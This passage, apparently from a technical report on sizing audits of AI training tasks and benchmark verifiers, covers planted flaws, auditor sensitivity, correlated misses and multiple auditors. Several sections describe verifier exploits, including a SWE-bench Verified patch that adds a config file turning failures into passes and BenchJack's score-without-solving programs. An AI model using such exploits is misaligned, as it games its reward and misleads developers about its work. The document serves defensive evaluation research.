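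A single planted flaw reveals very little about an auditor's detection rate. Zhang and colleagues tested the auditor they used on Agents' Last Exam on two verifiers, one written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The auditor reported nothing on the first and found the defect in the second. Finding the only planted flaw supports only a sensitivity above 5%, because an auditor that catches one flaw in 20 would also find it 5% of the time. The test also covered only the auditor, so it doesn't measure how many real flaws the later refuter stage discarded.

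QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* points out that Mills's own estimate had the same weakness. Someone who plants one error and finds it would conclude that they have found every natural error as well. Mills therefore added a test of the estimated number of natural errors. In the simple case, testers find every planted error and no natural ones. If the program contained one natural error that was no harder to find than the planted ones, the chance of it being the last one found would be one in two with one planted error and one in 20 with 19. Testers therefore have to plant 19 errors and find them all, without finding a natural one, to conclude with 95% confidence that there are no natural errors.

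### Clean controls

An auditor who flags every task will find every planted flaw. To tell this auditor from a good one, the developer must also count how many tasks known to be clean the auditor flags.

*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. The auditors were two language models that read records of an AI agent trading shares or using software tools. The experiment's design carries over to environment audits, but the auditors' scores don't, because the models weren't auditing training tasks.

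Xue made three versions of each of 100 records, with zero, one and two defects. In one trading record, the rules limit any holding to 35% of the portfolio. In the version with one defect, the agent intends to put 56% into a single holding, and the record shows this as approved without noting an exception. The version with two defects also lowers the intended share to 28%, which differs from the approved 56% without explanation. The table gives the number of records out of 100.

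| Auditor | No defect, reports one anyway | One defect, finds it | Two defects, finds that same defect | Two defects, finds both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98 | 92 | 81 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 45 | 78 | 37 | 23 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported defects in nearly all the clean records, so a flag from it is almost no evidence that a record is flawed, even though it looks like the better auditor when judged only on the records with one defect. It also added unsupported findings to 57 of the 78 records in which it found both defects.

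An unaltered control task may still contain natural flaws. If the auditor flags one and the developer counts it as a false alarm, the estimated specificity will be too low. Xue made a similar mistake in an earlier version of the experiment, where the answer key listed only one defect in records that had two, and auditors lost marks for reporting the other. For the new version, two separately written programs checked every record against the rules, and Xue used a record only if the violations they found matched the key exactly. Training tasks rarely have rules that a program can check so completely, so the developer should investigate every flag on a control before counting it as a false alarm.

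The original version of a task with a planted flaw makes a good control because the two differ only in the flaw. But the same auditor shouldn't see both in one session, since comparing them would reveal the flaw.

Showing that an auditor's specificity is high takes many clean tasks. If an auditor raises no false alarms on 20 clean tasks, the result supports only a specificity above 86%. Showing a specificity above 99% takes 299 clean tasks without a false alarm, so confirming each flag by execution is usually less work.

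### Plants that give themselves away

A planted flaw can be easier to find than a natural one because editing the file can leave traces. The test numbers may skip from four to six, a comment may describe a deleted check, or the file may have a newer date than the others. An agent that can read a task's version history could find every planted flaw without understanding any of them. The developer can make similar edits to the controls, such as rewording a comment or rewriting a test in an equivalent form, so that signs of editing no longer distinguish the planted tasks.

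The planted flaws themselves can also be too obvious. If half of them are verifiers that accept an empty file, almost any auditor will score well. A developer can check for this by running a very simple auditor on the same tasks, such as a script that submits an empty answer to each, and separately reporting the main auditor's detection rate on the plants that the simple one misses. Discarding the easy plants would make the estimated detection rate too low if some natural flaws are just as easy to find.

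In a planting study, perhaps half the tasks are flawed, while a real audit might be designed to detect a rate of 1%. People who keep finding flaws are likely to stay alert. Weinberg's radar operators needed some artificial aircraft on their screens to stay attentive, so an auditor may find a larger share of the flaws in a planting study than in a long audit where almost every task is clean. A language model that reads each task in a separate session has no information about the share of flawed tasks unless its prompt reveals it, but an agent that works through a whole folder may be able to infer it.

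One remedy is to plant the flaws in the real audit. If the developer added 20 tasks with planted flaws to an audit of 598, only about 3% of the tasks would be planted, so the auditor would be working under nearly normal conditions while the developer measured their sensitivity. The developer has to exclude the planted tasks from the audit's result, since finding a planted flaw is no evidence that the collection has natural ones.

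The prompt can also reveal the number of flaws. In Xue's older experiment, every prompt for the trading records stated that exactly one record had been tampered with, and every prompt for the tool-use records stated that exactly one step contained a single defect. On records with two real defects, the models reported exactly one of the two in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of record. They may have stopped looking after finding the one defect the prompt had mentioned.

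That explanation may be partly right, but the experiment can't establish it. A single act of tampering can break two rules, so the trading prompt didn't strictly limit answers to one finding. Some answers that named one of the two real defects also listed other supposed defects.

The prompt for the new experiment stated that a record might contain no defects, one, or several. In five of the six combinations of model and record source, recall of the first defect still fell when a second was present. The median fall over all six was 27 percentage points, and three of the falls remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. So the count stated in the older prompts can't be the whole reason that models missed defects. Xue changed both the records and the prompt, so how much the count contributed is unknown. Measuring its effect would require testing the same records with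 two prompts that differ only in whether they state the number of defects.

Both models were more likely to name at least one planted defect when a record had two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 97 of the 100 records with two defects and GLM-5 in 99, compared with 92 and 78 for the records with one defect. Extra flaws in a task therefore seem to help the audit if the developer discards every flagged task.

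Naming the type of flaw in the prompt also has a large effect. When Xue told the models which rule to check, recall of that defect in the older two-defect records rose from 30% to 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 32% to 93% for GLM-5. The study doesn't report how many more false alarms this caused, if any. A developer worried about one flaw might want to name it in the real audit. But if the flaw is named only in the planting study, the measured sensitivity will be much too high, so the planting study and the real audit should use the same prompt.

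### Do planted flaws behave like natural ones?

Even carefully hidden planted flaws may differ from the flaws people make by accident. Software researchers have studied this question for two decades using mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change made automatically, such as a plus sign turned into a minus.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with 38 real faults in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests each. On average, a set detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults, a difference too small to matter in practice.

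In seven smaller programs whose faults experienced engineers had made by hand, however, the test sets caught between 6 and 34 percentage points fewer of those faults than of the mutants. Andrews and colleagues concluded that handmade faults were harder to find than real ones and would lead researchers to underestimate how well their tests work.

But this is probably due more to how the faults were selected than to their being made by hand. The people who made them discarded 38% of their original set because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. An auditing team that discarded every planted flaw a first model could find would get a similarly distorted set. The evidence for mutants is also limited, since only one of the eight programs had real faults.

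*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used a much larger set of 357 real faults from five Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants. It checked whether each real fault was coupled to some of the mutants, meaning roughly that a test good enough to catch those mutants would also catch the real fault. This was true of 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among mutants, for example because the fix replaced one algorithm with another.

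The equivalent in a training task would be a verifier built on a wrong understanding of the task. Deleting a line from a good verifier can't create that flaw. Suppose 17% of natural flaws are of this kind, and an auditor catches 80% of the other flaws but none of these. A planting study would estimate the auditor's sensitivity at 80%, but the true figure would be 66%.

Just and colleagues also found that test suites catching more mutants tended to catch more real faults, even when they ran the same parts of the program. This is good evidence that planted flaws can show which of two auditors is better. It is weaker evidence that an auditor who finds 80% of planted flaws also finds 80% of natural ones, because the two rates can rise and fall together without being equal.

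*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the real faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. Making many random changes is therefore a poor way to imitate natural flaws. A developer would do better to plant flaws of the same types that earlier audits found.

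Planted faults can be harder to detect than real ones. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) examined errors that corrupt a program's internal state but disappear before they affect its output, so tests can't detect them. In unit tests, this almost never happened with real bugs but was much more common with mutants. An auditor who runs solutions through a verifier might similarly fail to trigger some plants, which is another reason to confirm each plant before using it.

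Some researchers have tried to make artificial faults more realistic by training models to write code that looks like real bugs. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, question whether faults that look real also behave like real ones. Only a fault's behaviour affects whether a test suite detects it, but an auditor who reads tasks also reacts to how a flaw looks, so both kinds of realism matter in a planting study. For the same reason, the studies of mutants are better evidence about auditors who attack tasks by running solutions than about those who read them.

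### Using flaws that someone later repaired

A developer can test the auditor on old versions of tasks whose natural flaws were later repaired, instead of planting flaws. The repair shows what was wrong, and the repaired version can serve as a control. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro have had large repairs.

Only some of these repairs will be usable. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They could compile both versions for 836 of them and reproduce the bug for 437. They then separated each fix from unrelated changes by hand, with two people reviewing each case, and were left with 357 usable faults, or 30% of the original list. At the same yield, the 480 SWE-bench Pro tasks that the maintainers repaired or removed would provide about 145 test cases. The actual number would be lower, because the removed tasks have no repaired version.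 Flaws caused by drift are also unusable unless the developer can recreate the old conditions.

Repaired flaws are natural, but they are only the ones somebody found, so an auditor's score on them may be too high. Rajan found four wrong solutions that had passed Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. The repaired version closed none of those four gaps, so a test built from the repairs would omit them all. The repairs are also public, so a language model's training data may include information about them. A new planted flaw that the developer keeps private doesn't have this problem.

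The two methods work best together. Suppose an auditor finds 24 of 30 plants but only 15 of 30 repaired natural flaws of the same types. The plants were probably too easy to find, so the developer should plan with a sensitivity of about 50% rather than 80%, which requires inspecting 598 tasks instead of 373 for a 1% design flaw rate.

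## What if the detection rate is uncertain or differs between kinds of flaw?

A clean audit can mean that flaws are rare or that the auditor misses many of them, because the probability of a clean audit, (1 − p·Se)ⁿ, depends on the flaw rate p and the sensitivity Se only through their product. p and Se are therefore not separately identifiable from such data.

A larger sample can't separate the flaw rate from the detection rate. After 5,980 clean inspections, the developer can rule out a product of the two rates above about 0.0005. But a product of 0.0005 could mean a flaw rate of 0.1% and an auditor who catches half the flaws, or a flaw rate of 5% and an auditor who catches one in 100.

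*A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* shows the problem in a simulation of 20,000 people, 1% of whom have a disease. Two screening tests catch 60% and 70% of the cases, and nobody checks the people who test negative on both. With good prior information about the tests' sensitivities, the 95% interval for the prevalence was 0.80% to 1.19%. With prior information about their specificities alone, it was 0.72% to 5.9%, and the interval for the first test's sensitivity was 2% to 96%.

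Inspecting each task more than once can supply some of the missing information. According to *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo*, someone who knows neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of a test, and can't check who is truly infected, needs at least two independent results per individual. Repeated inspections can still mislead if the detection rate varies. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* compares two imaginary landscapes in which researchers survey each site twice for a bird. In the first, the bird lives at 50% of the sites and each visit detects it 80% of the time. In the second, it lives at 80% of the sites, but the chance of detecting it at most of these is close to either 0 or 1. Both landscapes produce nearly the same numbers of sites with zero, one and two detections. The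 developer therefore needs outside evidence about the auditor, such as the result of a planting study.

### Two ways to use a planting result

Suppose the auditor found 40 of 50 planted flaws. With the point estimate of 80%, the formula gives 373 tasks for 95% power at a 1% design flaw rate. But an auditor with sensitivity below 80% could also have found 40 by luck.

One way to allow for this is to plan with a lower bound. The 95% interval for 40 out of 50 runs from 66.3% to 90%. Its lower end is also a one-sided 97.5% bound. The developer then plans for 97.5% power at that sensitivity:

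n = ln(0.025) / ln(1 − 0.01 × 0.663),

which rounds up to 555 tasks.

Both steps use 97.5% because either can fail. The lower bound is above the true sensitivity in at most 2.5% of planting studies. Otherwise, the audit misses a 1% flaw rate at most 2.5% of the time, so the combined risk is at most 5%. Using 95% in both steps would reduce the sample to about 440 tasks, but the combined risk could be almost 10%.

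The other way is to average over the sensitivities that the auditor might have. *Sample Size Calculations for Surveys to Substantiate Freedom of Populations* (Johnson, Christensen and colleagues, 2004) does this for animal diseases, and Green's program offers it as an option. Both describe the uncertain sensitivity with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In Green's version, the curve's shape is set by how many infected animals the test caught and missed in earlier studies. Here the corresponding counts are 40 planted flaws caught and 10 missed, which give a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. The developer averages (1 − p·Se)ⁿ over this distribution and finds that the smallest n that brings the average down to 5% is 376 tasks, only three more than the point estimate gives. A developer who treated every sensitivity as equally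 likely before the planting study would get 382.

The next table gives the power of each plan at a 1% flaw rate for three possible values of the true sensitivity.

| Plan | Tasks | Se = 66.3% | Se = 80% | Se = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 373 | 91.6% | 95.0% | 96.6% |
| Beta average | 376 | 91.8% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Lower bound | 555 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

The 376-task plan has 95% power on average over the sensitivities that the developer considers plausible, so a strong auditor's extra power makes up for a weak one's shortfall. This is reasonable if the developer cares about the average result of many audits. The 555-task plan limits the combined risk to 5% whatever the auditor's true sensitivity is. It suits a single audit that other people will rely on, because they depend on that one auditor's sensitivity rather than the average.

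The two sample sizes differ much more after a small planting study. If the auditor found eight of ten planted flaws, the lower bound on sensitivity falls to 44% and the required sample rises to 830 tasks, while averaging over the Beta distribution gives only 389. If the true sensitivity is 44%, an audit of 389 tasks has 82% power.

As a compromise, Green also suggests that cautious planners treat a low percentile of the Beta distribution as the known sensitivity. If the auditor caught 40 of 50 planted flaws, the fifth percentile is about 70%, and reaching 95% power then requires roughly 425 tasks.

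Uncertainty about false alarms increases the required sample more than uncertainty about missed flaws does. Green varied the amount of earlier evidence about each rate in an example based on the work of Johnson and colleagues, with a herd of 265 animals. The required sample depended much more on the evidence about specificity than on that about sensitivity. Confirming each flag by execution largely removes the uncertainty about false alarms, so the developer can spend more of the budget on measuring sensitivity.

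### Variation between tasks and between audits

When easy and hard flaws are mixed at random in a large collection, only the auditor's average sensitivity affects the chance of a detection. Suppose half the flaws are easy and the auditor catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and the auditor catches 10%. The average sensitivity is 50%, so each draw produces a detection with probability p × 0.5, where p is the flaw rate, just as it would if the auditor caught 50% of both kinds. The 598-task plan for a sensitivity of 50% therefore still has 95% power at a 1% flaw rate.

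In a small collection, this kind of variation can even help. If two tasks are flawed and the auditor has a 90% chance of catching one and a 10% chance of catching the other, it will miss both in 9% of audits that cover every task. With a 50% chance of catching each, it would miss both in 25% of them.

The sensitivity may instead be the same for every task in the audit but unknown to the developer. For example, a language model might catch 90% of flaws if it has understood its instructions and 10% if it hasn't, and the developer considers the two equally likely. At a 1% flaw rate, the 598-task audit finds no flaws 0.4% of the time in the first case and 55% of the time in the second. The average is 27.7%, so the power is about 72% instead of 95%. Reaching 95% would take 2,302 tasks. If a collection with a 1% flaw rate passes the 598-task audit, there is a 99% chance that the auditor's sensitivity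 was 10%.

Uncertainty about a sensitivity shared by the whole audit always lowers the power below its value at the average sensitivity, because a drop in sensitivity raises the chance of finding nothing by more than an equal rise lowers it. For example, if that chance is 5% at a sensitivity of 50%, it is 50 percentage points higher at a sensitivity of 10%, but less than five points lower at 90%, since it can't go below zero. The same is true at other sensitivities because (1 − p·Se)ⁿ is a convex function of Se, which means that the average of its values at two points is always higher than its value at the midpoint.

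When the uncertainty is small, so is the loss. If σ is the standard deviation of the shared sensitivity, the chance of finding nothing rises by a factor of about

1 + (n·p·σ)² / 2.

For the auditor who found 40 of 50 planted flaws, σ is 0.056, and the chance rises from 5% to 5.1% in a 373-task audit. This is why averaging over the Beta distribution added only three tasks. A larger spread may not matter much either. In tests by Tu and colleagues, the coding agent Codex's exact recall was 83% on one benchmark and 58% on another. If a new collection were equally likely to resemble either, a plan based on the average would need 424 tasks and have 94.3% power.

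The developer can plant flaws in several audit sessions to find out which kind of variation there is. If the auditor finds 18 of 20 planted flaws in one session and 2 of 20 in the next, the sensitivity varies between sessions, and combining the results into 20 of 40 would hide that variation. Planting flaws in the real audit is most useful because it measures the auditor's sensitivity in that session.

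### Flaws that an auditor never finds

If the auditor's sensitivity to some type of flaw is zero, the chance of missing all flaws of that type is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, however large the sample size n is.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* gives an example of a flaw that some auditors can't find. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, one task is to send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. A solution that sends the last one twice also passes, because the tests match requests to coworkers without counting them. Auditors who look for exploits by checking whether a trick changes the score can't find this flaw, because the duplicate request leaves the score the same. The duplicate shows up only in the app's stored data.

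The study also tested the verifiers of AppWorld and of WorkArena, an office-software benchmark, with solutions that left out work or entered wrong values. The verifiers rejected 252 of these 261 attempts, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already held the right value. An auditor who tried only these two kinds of mistake would have found nothing wrong with either benchmark, even with thousands more attempts. All 42 confirmed errors came from attempts that completed the task but also made a change nobody had asked for. The study's author wrote the attempts after reading the verifiers' code, so the difference between these results partly reflects where he chose to look.

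An auditor can have a blind spot even within a type of flaw they know to look for. WorkArena's forms have a script that sets a warning flag when someone edits a field outside the task. The flag is stored in the web page, so submitting the form usually clears it by loading a new page. When the verifier ran after every field entry, it rejected all 12 attempts that filled in the extra field first. It gave full reward to all 8 that filled in an extra text or reference field last. An auditor who always filled in the extra field first would conclude that the check works.

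Language models also often fail to recognise unwanted changes. The study cites a test in which models judged recordings of AI agents using a computer. GPT-5.5 did best on the 232 recordings with harmful side effects, but it identified the mistake in only 24.1% of them. The models were judging attempts, so this figure isn't a sensitivity for auditing tasks, but it is a good reason to measure the detection rate for this type of flaw separately.

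### Planning for each type of flaw

A developer can avoid hiding a blind spot in an average by calculating a sample size for each type. If p_k is the design flaw rate for type k and Se_k is the auditor's sensitivity to it, the sample is

n_k = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p_k·Se_k).

If an audit finds no flaws of type k, the upper bound on the rate of that type is the earlier bound with Se_k in place of Se.

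The next table applies both formulas at 95%, with invented sensitivities. The design flaw rate is higher for missing instructions because tests that reject correct work usually do less harm in training.

| Type of flaw | Design flaw rate | Se | Tasks needed | Rates ruled out by 598 clean inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check accepts wrong work | 1% | 80% | 373 | Above 0.6% |
| Missing instruction causes rejection of correct work | 5% | 50% | 119 | Above 1.0% |
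| Verifier accepts unrequested changes | 1% | 10% | 2,995 | Above 5.0% |
| Flaw in code that the auditor never opens | 1% | 0% | No number is enough | None |

If the auditor looks for every type in each task, one sample can cover them all, but it must be as large as the largest size in the column. Here the third type would raise the sample from 373 tasks to 2,995. Adding a program that repeats the last action of a correct solution and compares the stored data would probably take less work. If the program caught 90% of these flaws, the sample for this type would need only 332 tasks.

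The 95% chance of detection applies to each type separately. To have a 95% chance of detecting all of the first three types when all are present at their design rates, the developer can divide the 5% risk of missing a type equally among them and plan for 98.3% power on each. This raises the sample for the first type from 373 tasks to 510.

Planning by type also requires more planted flaws. A developer who divides 50 planted flaws equally among five types has ten of each. If the auditor finds eight of the ten, the lower-bound method gives the 830 tasks calculated earlier. If the auditor finds none, the lower bound is zero and the formula can't give a sample size, so the developer needs a different auditor for that type.

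Developers cannot plant a type of flaw that nobody has thought of. An audit report should therefore list the types it covers and give a sensitivity and a bound for each. An overall bound would wrongly suggest that the audit also covers unlisted types.

### Flaws that many tasks share

The sample-size formula treats each flawed task as a separate chance for the auditor to notice a flaw, but many flaws are in code that a whole collection of tasks uses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark scores attempts, look for eight kinds of flaw, and write a program that gets a high score without solving any tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, although some weren't exploitable on their own. Most affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Its programs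 got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten, mainly by using flaws that affected every task.

One of these flaws is in SWE-bench Verified, which runs the model's patch and the tests in the same software container. Before testing, the benchmark restores the test files that the patch might have altered, but it leaves new files in place. A patch can therefore add a short configuration file that the testing program loads automatically and that turns every failure into a pass. An auditor who reads each task's description, tests and reference solution, but not the shared code that runs them, could inspect all 500 tasks without finding this flaw.

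Suppose a single shared flaw affects a share p of the tasks, and the auditor either recognises it wherever it occurs or never does. The audit detects it only if the sample includes an affected task and the auditor is able to recognise the flaw, so the power is

Se · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

If an auditor either catches a kind of flaw every time or misses it every time, the power of the audit can never exceed the auditor's sensitivity. For a flaw that affects 5% of the tasks and a sensitivity of 50%, the usual formula gives 119 tasks for 95% power. That sample would almost certainly include an affected task, but the real power would be just under 50%, and inspecting 10,000 tasks would barely raise it.

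Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study the same problem in safety tests of software. Their model has two parameters. One is the probability x that a test fails, and the other is the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability that n tests all pass is

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

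If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − x, so a thousand tests provide no more evidence than one.

In an audit, a detection corresponds to a failure in the model, and its probability x is p·Se. With x at 0.005, an audit of 598 tasks has 95% power if the inspections are independent. Power falls to 78% if half of all detections are immediately followed by another (λ = 0.5), and to 26% if nine in ten are (λ = 0.9). The n inspections are equivalent to roughly n(1 − λ) independent ones, which is 299 in the first case and 60 in the second. This model suits an auditor who works through a folder where similar tasks are next to each other. Drawing tasks at random separates the similar ones, but it doesn't help if the auditor misses the same flaw every time it appears.

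In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found that a run of tests without failures can sometimes justify less confidence in the software than a run with a few failures. A long run of passes may mean that the software is reliable, or only that the results are strongly correlated. Similarly, an auditor who flags nothing in 598 tasks may have inspected a sound collection or may be making the same mistake on every task. Planting a few flaws in the same audit would help distinguish these cases.

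### Choosing what to sample

If tasks from the same template share both their flaws and the auditor's misses, the developer should count templates instead of tasks. AppWorld builds three versions of a task from each template. When the side-effects study made the same change to the solutions of tasks from the same template, every version got the same verdict in 107 of 109 groups. The duplicate write passed on six of 48 tasks, which were all three versions of two of the 16 templates.

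Six out of 48 and two out of 16 are both 12.5%, but their margins of error differ. If the tasks had been drawn independently and at random, the 95% interval would be about 5% to 25% for six out of 48 and about 2% to 38% for two out of 16. Neither interval is a valid estimate for AppWorld as a whole, because the study used a fixed set of handwritten changes and isn't presented as a measure of how common the flaw is.

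Sampling by template can save a lot of work. Suppose a collection has 3,000 tasks from 100 templates of equal size, five of the templates are flawed, and the auditor recognises each shared flaw with probability 50%. The usual formula gives a sample of 119 tasks at a 5% flaw rate. If the auditor draws them at random, some templates appear several times and others not at all, and the power is about 89%. Inspecting one task from each template takes 100 inspections and has 97% power. Reading the other 2,900 tasks would add nothing, because the auditor would catch or miss each shared flaw just as before.

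Inspecting more than one task per template helps when a flaw affects only some of the template's tasks. A developer can calculate how many tasks and templates to inspect by running Ausvet's online calculator, *Sample size to achieve specified population level*, twice. The first run gives the number of tasks to inspect in each template for a chosen chance of detecting a flaw in a bad one. The second uses that chance as the sensitivity and gives the number of templates. Suppose 5% of the templates are bad, half the tasks in each bad template are flawed, and the auditor independently catches half of those. With one task per template, a 95% chance of detecting at least one bad template requires 239 templates. Inspecting three tasks per template reduces the number of templates to 103 but raises the number of tasks to 309.

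The better choice depends on how long the auditor needs to understand a template's shared code and to check each task. If these take 20 minutes and five minutes, the first plan takes about 100 hours and the second about 60. If an auditor who misses a flaw in one task misses it in all the template's tasks, the second plan needs 136 templates and about 79 hours. Ausvet's *Calculate sample sizes for 2-stage freedom survey* finds the cheapest combination of herds and animals to test when herds differ in size. *Sample Size Calculations for Disease Freedom and Prevalence Estimation Surveys* (Johnson, Branscum and Gardner, 2006) also allows some groups to have no disease while its prevalence varies among the others. This probably describes templates better than one fixed rate for all the bad ones.

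Code that every task uses needs its own audit, separate from the sample of tasks. The BenchJack results suggest that one inspection isn't enough. After Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the flaws, the original exploits almost stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again, it found new ways to cheat, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10%.

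A collection usually has only one such body of shared code, so there is nothing more to sample. If the code has one flaw and the auditor has a 50% chance of recognising it, the audit has 50% power. The developer can raise the power only by making the inspection more thorough or by having someone else inspect the code as well.

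## Do second auditors and repeated passes help?

A second auditor catches some of the flaws that the first one misses. If their misses are independent, a flaw escapes both auditors with probability (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂). For any number of auditors, the combined sensitivity is

1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)(1 − Se₃)…,

provided that a flag from any one of them counts. Two auditors who each catch half the flaws would catch 75% together, and five would catch 97%. Real auditors tend to miss the same flaws, so the actual gain is usually smaller.

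### Five models and 24 issues

The BIXBench test, in which five models looked for 24 issues that experts had already identified, offers a check on the formula. The models' exact recalls were 45.8%, 37.5%, 50.0%, 54.2% and 33.3%. If their misses were independent, the five together would match

1 − 0.542 × 0.625 × 0.5 × 0.458 × 0.667 = 94.8%

of the issues, or about 23 of the 24. Tu and colleagues report that they matched 20, or 83.3%. With independent misses and equally difficult issues, four or more would escape all five models only about 3% of the time.

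The table compares the number of issues that none, one, two or more of the models matched with the numbers that independence would give.

| Models that matched the issue | Issues expected | Issues observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 4 |
| One | 5.1 | 5 |
| Two | 8.3 | 4 |
| Three or more | 9.4 | 11 |

The first and last rows contain more issues than expected. Some issues were easy for most of the models, and others were hard for all of them.

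A second round added little when Tu and colleagues ran the five models again with summaries of an AI agent's attempts at each task. Individual results changed a lot, with Gemini 3.0 Flash going from 11 exact matches to 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 falling from 13 to 8. But the second round matched only one issue that the first had not, bringing the total to 21. If all ten passes had missed issues independently, the chance of even one issue being missed by all of them would have been less than 6%.

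The 83.3% also depends on which model judges whether a report matches an issue. When Tu and colleagues repeated the matching with two other models, the five auditors' combined total fell from 20 issues to 19 with one and 17 with the other.

A developer who relied on the formula would plan too small an audit. For 95% power at a 1% design flaw rate, a sensitivity of 94.8% requires 315 tasks, while 83.3% requires 358. It is safer to give all the auditors the same planted flaws and count the flaws that at least one auditor finds.

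### Flaws that are hard for everyone

The formula requires conditional independence, meaning that among flawed tasks, a miss by one auditor doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Auditors with the same average sensitivity can violate this condition if some flaws are harder to detect than others.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each auditor catches 90% of the easy half of the flaws and 10% of the hard half, or 50% overall. Two auditors together catch 99% of the easy flaws and 19% of the hard ones, which averages 59% instead of the 75% the formula gives. Five auditors catch 70% instead of 97%. After the first two passes, nearly all the remaining flaws are hard, so each further pass finds few.

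In BIXBench, all five models missed one issue even when partial matches counted. The issue was a question that asked for a "frequency ratio" without defining it. No model fully matched three other issues, though at least one model partly matched each. Tu and colleagues attribute these three misses to conventions of the scientific field. Another model with the same gap in its knowledge would probably miss them too.

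Auditors who work in different ways can together catch more flaws than the formula predicts. If one catches 30% of the flaws, all of them in scoring code, and another catches 40%, all of them in task descriptions, they catch 70% together, while the formula gives 58%. Rajan's attacks and corrupted outputs, described earlier, came close to this, because each exposed flaws that the other missed.

High agreement between two auditors is not evidence that both are right, because two auditors with the same blind spots would agree as often as two excellent ones. Buchanan and colleagues had two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, classify all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 by type of defect, including "no defect". The assistants' agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers note that agreement measures consistency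 rather than correctness.

Cheaper models agreed much less about drift, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.41. Buchanan and colleagues detected drift by rerunning each task's reference solution instead of adding more models.

### More auditors raise more false alarms

If one auditor's flag is enough to flag a task, a clean task passes only if every auditor passes it. When the auditors' errors are independent, their combined specificity is the product of their individual specificities. Five auditors with 95% specificity each would have a combined specificity of 77%, and would wrongly flag about 68 of 299 clean tasks, compared with about 15 for one auditor.

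In the BIXBench test, Claude Opus 4.6 alone reported 66 findings, of which 45 matched nothing on the experts' list. The five models together reported 383, counting duplicates, of which 272 matched nothing. The extra models raised the number of exactly matched issues from 13 to 20, but someone had to check about six times as many findings.

Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 unmatched findings in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each, because each finding cited the lines it was about. Checking a finding by running the code would take much longer. The largest group, 112 findings, consisted of general complaints about scoring with no demonstrated harm.

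Requiring several auditors to agree reduces false alarms but also discards real flaws. At least two of the five models matched 15 of the 24 issues (62.5%), and at least three matched 11 (45.8%), so a majority vote had lower recall than Claude Opus 4.6 alone. A developer who can confirm flags by running code should usually check every auditor's flags instead of holding a vote.

### A second pass or a fresh task?

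Each extra pass uses time that the auditor could spend on a task nobody has inspected. In a very large collection, a first pass over a task has a probability p·Se of detecting a flaw. A second, independent pass has a probability p·Se(1 − Se) of detecting a flaw that the first missed. This is always smaller, so inspecting a new task is better if both passes take the same time.

For example, with a 1% flaw rate and a sensitivity of 50%, one pass over each of 598 tasks gives 95% power. Two passes over each task raise the sensitivity to 75% and reduce the sample to 398 tasks, but increase the total to 796 passes.

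Rajan's repeated attack shows how quickly the gain from repeated passes can shrink. Rajan attacked 49 tasks three times each, 147 attempts in total, and found 35 hackable tasks. At the average rate of a single run, attacking 147 similar tasks once each would have found about 85.

The comparison changes if each new task has a set-up cost. An auditor may need to install software or read a long specification before the first pass, and doesn't have to repeat this for the second. Let s be the set-up cost per task, a the cost of each pass and r the number of passes. A task then costs s + r·a, and r independent passes catch a share 1 − (1 − Se)ʳ of the flaws. When flaws are rare, the best r is the one that gives the most sensitivity per unit of cost, so the developer should maximise

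(1 − (1 − Se)ʳ) / (s + r·a).

Suppose set-up takes four minutes, each pass takes one minute, and the auditor catches 40% of flaws per pass. The last two columns give the audit needed for 95% power at a 1% flaw rate.

| Passes per task | Combined sensitivity | Sensitivity per minute | Tasks | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.080 | 748 | 3,740 |
| 2 | 64.0% | 0.107 | 467 | 2,802 |
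| 3 | 78.4% | 0.112 | 381 | 2,667 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 0.109 | 343 | 2,744 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 0.102 | 324 | 2,916 |

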